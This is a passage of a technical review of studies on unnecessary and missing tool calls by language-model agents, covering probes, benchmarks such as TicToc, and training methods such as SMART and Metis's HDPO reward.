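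A related experiment gives more reason for caution. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter label, counting a tool as unnecessary only if the model answered correctly in all ten attempts without it. They tested four small Qwen and Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. Their probes worked well on arithmetic, where longer expressions are visibly harder, but less well on the factual questions, whose wording gives little hint of difficulty. One would expect this pattern if the probes rely partly on surface cues.

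The models either called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one they needed in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 of the 3,422 problems it could reliably solve alone, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call it when it should have.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether the model would actually make a call. When the model chooses its first token, this probe and the one for need relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden state. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap" and attribute most of the mismatches to it. The information about need was still usable, since using the need probe to force or block calls cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

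A probe of this kind might work for visible values, because whether a value is in the context depends on the text the model has just processed. The most direct evidence is a single conversation about finance in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). A probe's estimate of the need for a tool was 0.55 to 0.88 on steps that required new data, and fell to 0.20 on a follow-up turn that required none, although the subject was still finance. The conversation was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliable the probe would be.

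### Need, utility and cost

When2Tool labels a tool necessary if the model fails without it, but a tool can also fail to help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore separate three considerations. They run each task once without the tool and once with a compulsory call, and score both answers from 0 to 1:

- Need: the model needs help if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level.
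- Utility: this is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and it can be negative.
- Affordability: a call is worth making if the expected gain exceeds its cost. If the budget allows only *K* calls, the best choice is the *K* tasks with the largest gains.

Need limits a tool's utility. A model that already scores 1 without the tool cannot gain from it and may score lower with it. Running code on a value the model can read perfectly therefore has a utility of at most zero, and it always uses extra compute.

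Wu and colleagues tested six open models and GPT-5.5 with a search tool and a calculator, neither of which runs code. In one test, the models described 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, and were scored on the share of their claims that were correct. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the 350 answers that had room to improve, but 32% of the 150 answers that were already good got worse. Some of those scores would have dropped even without search, because the model's writing and the automated scoring both vary, and a score near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

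GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. When free to choose, it searched for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85. Picking the better option for each entity in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches for 39%. That isn't a realistic target, because hindsight also benefits from random variation, but it suggests that the model often searched for the wrong entities. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched even after answering, when asked separately, that it needed no help.

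The calculator tests are closer to in-context reasoning, because the prompt contains all the numbers. One of them, GSM-Hard, is a version of GSM8K with very large numbers. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, called the calculator on 97% of the GSM-Hard problems and solved 2%. When limited to the first 20% of its calls, it solved 14%. It often failed to use the calculator properly, so even calls it needed could make its answers worse.

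Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the models' hidden states to predict need. On GSM-Hard, it reduced Gemma 3 27B's call rate from 94% to 29% and raised its score from 0.56 to 0.59. For Mistral Small 3.1, the classifier raised the call rate from 5% to 43%, and the score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. A second classifier, trained to predict utility, was less reliable. Predicting utility requires anticipating what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

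All these models could write at most 512 tokens, and all except GPT-5.5 had a context of 4,096 tokens. On problems with several steps, a tight limit can make a tool look more necessary than it would be for a model with more tokens available.

### Tests that put the answer in the transcript

In the tests above, the model has to work out or remember the answer. A closer test of visible values would put the answer in an earlier tool result and check whether the model calls a tool again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) presents such a test, TicToc, built from 1,864 conversations. In some, the user repeats a question that a tool has already answered. In others, the user asks about one item in a list that a tool has returned, which is the same kind of extraction as reading a landing time from a flight notice.

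TicToc also varies how much time passes before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer from the transcript or call a tool for fresh information. The researchers kept 3,016 cases with clear agreement, and people preferred a direct answer in 1,904 of them. Each model's score is the average of how often it called a tool when people wanted a call and how often it answered directly when they did not, so guessing would score 50%.

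None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with the time shown on every message. Without the times, the best scored just over 55%, as expected when a model lacks information the people had. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool in nearly every conversation, even when the answer was already available and still valid. The OpenAI and Qwen models mostly answered from the transcript, so they made fewer unnecessary calls but also missed necessary ones.

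Models called tools more often as conversations grew longer. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign that earlier results are out of date. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also found that unnecessary searching can compound over several turns.

In a quarter of all cases, Qwen3-1.7B concluded in its written reasoning that it should answer directly, then called a tool anyway. These cases accounted for 61% of the calls it made against people's preference. The rate was about 2% for Qwen3-32B. A brief reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect on any model. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most others. Training on part of the data greatly improved the open models that received it.

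TicToc is an imperfect match for unnecessary code because it involves elapsed time. An agent asked about a flight two hours after reading the notice has a good reason to fetch a new one, but not to run a parser on the old one, because the parser can only return what the notice already says.

### Counting repeated calls

Another approach is to let agents work normally and count the calls that repeat earlier ones. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined 5,577 pairs of consecutive web searches and found that in 9% the second search only reworded the first. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash made at least one identical repeat call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question sets when it planned one step at a time. When it planned all its calls in advance, the rate was 1.9% on one set and 5.9% on the other. Many of the repeats were retries after a call that had failed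 or returned nothing, so the model did not already have the answer.

In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model labels each call efficient, redundant, a justified attempt or a justified retry. Any call on a task that needs no tools counts as redundant. An agent that never calls a tool gets a perfect efficiency score, even if it should have called one, so the score is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

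Many of these counts would miss a program that parses a visible value. In *MEMTRACK* (2025), a judge model looks for repeated retrievals but is told not to count calls to "different tools entirely". If an agent fetched a flight notice with one tool and then searched its text with Python, the search would not count as redundant. *CARE-PO* (2026) has a broader category that would include the search, covering calls whose observation "carries no new task-relevant information". Its stricter measure of repetition would miss the search because it requires the same tool and nearly the same arguments.

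## Training models to make fewer needless calls: SMART and Metis

The instructions in When2Tool are meant to override a model's habits. Training can change those habits, but it may also cause them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, there is no penalty for an extra tool call.

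### A reward that puts no price on calls

Zeng and colleagues express this argument as a condition. A model that maximises its reward should call a tool only if

gain in the probability of a right answer > (λ ÷ *R*) · extra cost of the call

Here *R* is the reward for a right answer, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes resource use. If training rewards only right answers, λ is zero, so a call is justified even if it raises accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

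The condition explains less about visible values than it seems to. Parsing a value with code brings no gain when the model can already read it reliably, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. The model would have to learn the habit of using code on problems where it helps and then carry that habit over to problems where it doesn't.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested a similar carry-over. They trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python, and rewarded only correct answers. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry. When the researchers put the tag on GSM8K problems after training, the agent's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

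Without such tags, the agents rarely searched on mathematics problems, so the answer-only reward was not enough to produce the habit. Tags that suggested code had little effect on how often the agents ran Python for factual questions. The researchers think this is because the agents had learned to search well but had made little progress with mathematics.

### Tool calls before and after a penalty

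Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with a Python interpreter on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. On problems from AIME, a hard school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8. It also solved many more problems, so some of the extra calls were presumably useful.

Training then continued with a small penalty for calls. A right answer earned 1 point, minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets.

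| Model | Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With penalty | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
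| Qwen2.5-32B | With penalty | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Averaged over the three tests, the penalty cut calls by two thirds for the smaller model and by about 60% for the larger one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger. On GSM8K, the penalty eliminated nearly all of the smaller model's calls without reducing its accuracy, which is good evidence that the model hadn't needed them.

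The evidence that the answer-only reward causes overuse is weaker. Training with this reward increased the larger model's calls on AIME but halved them on GSM8K, where calls were least necessary. Zeng and colleagues note that models trained with it made 65% more calls on easy GSM8K problems than general open models. But the four trained models ranged from 0.21 to 3.09 calls per problem, so other differences in their training must matter a great deal.

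Studies of agents that work with images found a different pattern. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use fell towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy improved. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rewarded only for accuracy continued to make about one call per question. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) argues that a standard training method gives models too little practice with tools. Rewarding only the answer therefore permits needless calls, but whether they increase depends on the model and the task.

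### Do models misjudge what they can do?

Zeng and colleagues propose a second cause: models underestimate what they can do without tools, which the paper calls a "knowledge epistemic illusion". To test this, they had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools, then eight times with Python available. Models that judged their abilities well would call Python less often on problems they could reliably solve alone, but these models did not. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and it often made none on problems it almost always got wrong.

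This shows that the models' tool calls did not match their ability, but not that the models misjudged their ability. A model might call Python out of habit, without estimating its ability at all. The hidden-state probes described earlier suggest that a model's hidden states can contain usable information about whether it needs a tool, even when that information doesn't affect whether it calls one.

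To reduce needless calls, Zeng and colleagues used preference training, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did for mathematical solutions. Each training pair contrasted a solution that used few or no calls with one that used many. For ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The paper's abstract highlights this reduction, but calls fell by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B.

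The test set also favours a large reduction, because 1,319 of its 1,379 problems come from GSM8K, the source of the training pairs. ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on AIME 2025. The method therefore worked best on easy problems similar to those in training, where calls were least useful.

### How SMART labels each step

*SMART* tries to teach models to tell necessary calls from unnecessary ones through worked examples. It first tested two older agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 GSM8K problems that need no tools. Although both were prompted to use tools only when necessary, XAgent saved results to files for no reason, and AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already produced an answer. The agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

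The researchers then built a dataset of more than 3,000 questions, each combining parts that a model handles well with parts it finds difficult:

1. GPT-4o split each question into smaller goals.
2. It labelled each goal as needing a tool or not, using the known solution as a guide. The researchers discarded questions whose goals all had the same label.
3. For goals that needed a tool, it ran code, searched the web or asked the user. It worked through the other goals in words.
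4. It added a sentence to each step explaining why the model did or didn't need a tool.

People checked 5% of the data at each stage and approved more than 95% of what they saw. The researchers used the dataset to train five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The questions cover three domains. Math mixes simple arithmetic with harder calculations, and Time mixes stable facts with ones that change quickly. Intention consists of vague requests that require the agent to ask about the user's preferences.

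### What the SMART percentages measure

The paper reports 24% fewer tool calls and over 37% better performance. For calls, the baseline is the same model before this training, with the tools available and free to choose. For performance, it is the best of up to three versions of the model: that one, the untrained model reasoning without tools, and, for the two smallest models, one trained to reason without tools. The results by domain, averaged over the five models, are very uneven:

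| Domain | Change in calls | Relative change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Math | −65% | +7% |
| Time | −40% | +16% |
| Intention | +33% | +58%, +79% and +26% on three measures |

The 24% figure is the average of the three changes in calls, and the 37% figure is the average of the five changes in performance. Most of the improvement therefore comes from Intention, where the models made more calls because they asked users for details they had previously ignored. The Math result is the most relevant to unnecessary code. There the models made far fewer calls and their accuracy rose slightly on average, though one of the five models, Mistral Small, lost 6.25 points.

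None of the baselines had been trained on solutions that use tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of ordinary training on tool use.

The claim that trained models make one fifth as many calls on unfamiliar tests refers to MINTQA, a set of questions about new and obscure facts. Training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calls per question from 4.03 to 1.06 and Mistral 7B's from 6.46 to 0.99, and both models became more accurate. On GSM8K, the trained Llama model still made 0.76 calls per problem and solved 83.4%. The original solved 82.3% without tools, so most of the trained model's remaining calls were probably unnecessary too.

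### How Metis separates accuracy from economy

Metis is an agent that answers questions about images and can run Python or search the web. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained it from Qwen3-VL-8B with Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), a method they describe in *Act Wisely*.

The method builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times. Training scores each attempt by the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Yan and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and fewer calls in one reward works badly here, because a small penalty for calls has little effect beside the much larger differences between right and wrong answers, while a large one discourages calls the model needs.

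HDPO therefore calculates two scores. The accuracy score compares all the attempts. The economy score compares only the correct ones, each of which earns

economy reward = 1 ÷ (number of calls + 1)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three are correct, with zero, one and three calls, and one is wrong with zero calls. The correct attempts score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.58. Training favours only the correct attempt without calls, because only it scores above the average. The wrong attempt gets no score for avoiding calls and is left out of the average. If it had counted as a zero, the average would have been 0.44, and training would also have favoured the attempt with one call.

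If fewer than two attempts are correct, the economy score has no effect. The model therefore tends to learn to solve a problem before it learns to solve it cheaply. Yan and colleagues give accuracy a weight of 1 and tested several weights for economy:

| Weight on economy | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
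| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

A moderate weight gave the best accuracy on every benchmark, and a weight of 0.20 lost part of the gain. These results support putting some pressure on the model to make fewer calls, but they don't test the main argument for HDPO, because none of the versions combines the two rewards. Zeng and colleagues did combine them, and their penalty removed most calls with little loss of accuracy.

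### The fall from 98% to 2%

*Act Wisely* reports a tool-use rate of 98% for the version trained only on accuracy and 2% for Metis. This difference is what Metis is best known for, as a reduction in redundant tool calls. Yan and colleagues describe the calls as redundant in one passage, but they don't define the term or count redundant calls separately. Their abstract and code summary refer simply to tool calls. The paper gives the figures as an example and doesn't name the benchmark they come from.

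The higher accuracy suggests that the model could do without many of the original calls, but it does not establish that 98% of them were redundant, or that 2% of Metis's calls are.

Besides HDPO, the data preparation also discouraged needless calls. Before the reinforcement learning, Yan and colleagues removed training examples that the base model could solve without tools in eight out of eight attempts. They also had another model reject pointless operations, such as rotating an image that was already clear. The accuracy-only version had the same preparation, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two rates, but HDPO might give different results without it.

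A low call rate also doesn't show that an agent calls tools at the right times. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, tested Metis and three other visual agents on five benchmarks. They scored each agent by averaging how often it avoided tools on questions it could reliably answer alone and how often it used them on questions it usually got wrong. An agent that always used tools would score 50%, as would one that never did. Most of the four agents scored close to 50% or lower, and tools barely improved their accuracy.

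### The risk to useful checks

A reward that counts calls penalizes a useful check as much as a needless parser. Under Zeng and colleagues' penalty, a right answer earns about 2 points more than a wrong one, and each call subtracts 0.05. By their condition, a check increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least about 2.5 percentage points. Checking a sum that the model gets right 99% of the time would therefore lower the expected reward, even if the remaining errors were serious for the user.

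HDPO's economy reward falls most at the first call, from 1 to 0.5, whereas a fourth call lowers it only from 0.25 to 0.2. An agent that reasons in words and then runs one check therefore loses half of this reward. Metis's system prompt also discourages verification "as a routine step".

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to protect such checks. It compares three models solving puzzles and mathematics problems with an interpreter. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, verified results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned failed approaches in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two.

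Results from three models can't show that these behaviours cause success, so the researchers also trained models on solutions rewritten to include them. After reinforcement learning, this training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on three mathematics tests from 44.7 to 49.5 and that of its coding version from 51.6 to 52.8. The score of Qwen3-8B, which already used the behaviours often, fell from 74.0 to 65.6. Checking seems to help some models, but the study did not compare individual calls with reasoning in words, so it gives no rule for when a call is worth making.

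Strong penalties may also teach a model to avoid tools altogether. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of this risk when penalties are applied early in training. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found a similar effect in a visual agent trained without tools. The agent later made fewer harmful calls, mainly because it made fewer calls of any kind.

Beacon's reward is more selective. A correct attempt that uses code earns 1, unless any of eight attempts succeeds without code, in which case it earns 0.25. This avoids discouraging calls on hard problems, but one lucky guess without code is enough to reduce the reward for a careful solution that uses it.

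### From facts and images to visible values

SMART's Time questions and MINTQA concern facts that a model may or may not have in its weights. The model has to judge what it knows to avoid a needless search, but it has to notice what it has just read to avoid writing a needless parser. Training on the first skill might not improve the second, and *SMART* did not test whether it does.

The mathematics results are closer, because the prompt supplies the numbers, although the model still has to calculate with them.

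In one published example, Metis reads legible text from an image and answers without running code. In another, it uses code to enlarge part of a chart whose curves are too small to tell apart. The enlarged image gives the model detail it could not see before, whereas running a parser on a value it can already see would give it no new detail.

Neither Metis nor Zeng and colleagues' models would have trained much on simple reading tasks. For Metis, Yan and colleagues kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and Zeng and colleagues' training method skips problems on which every attempt succeeds. Both methods would probably exclude a question such as when the plane lands. Such questions should be easy to train on, because with even a very small penalty, writing a needless parser lowers the model's reward.

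Another option is to penalise only unnecessary calls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge each call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it considered unnecessary. Searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy generally held steady or improved. The judge received the question and the call but not the earlier tool results. It would also need the flight notice itself to identify a search through it as needless.
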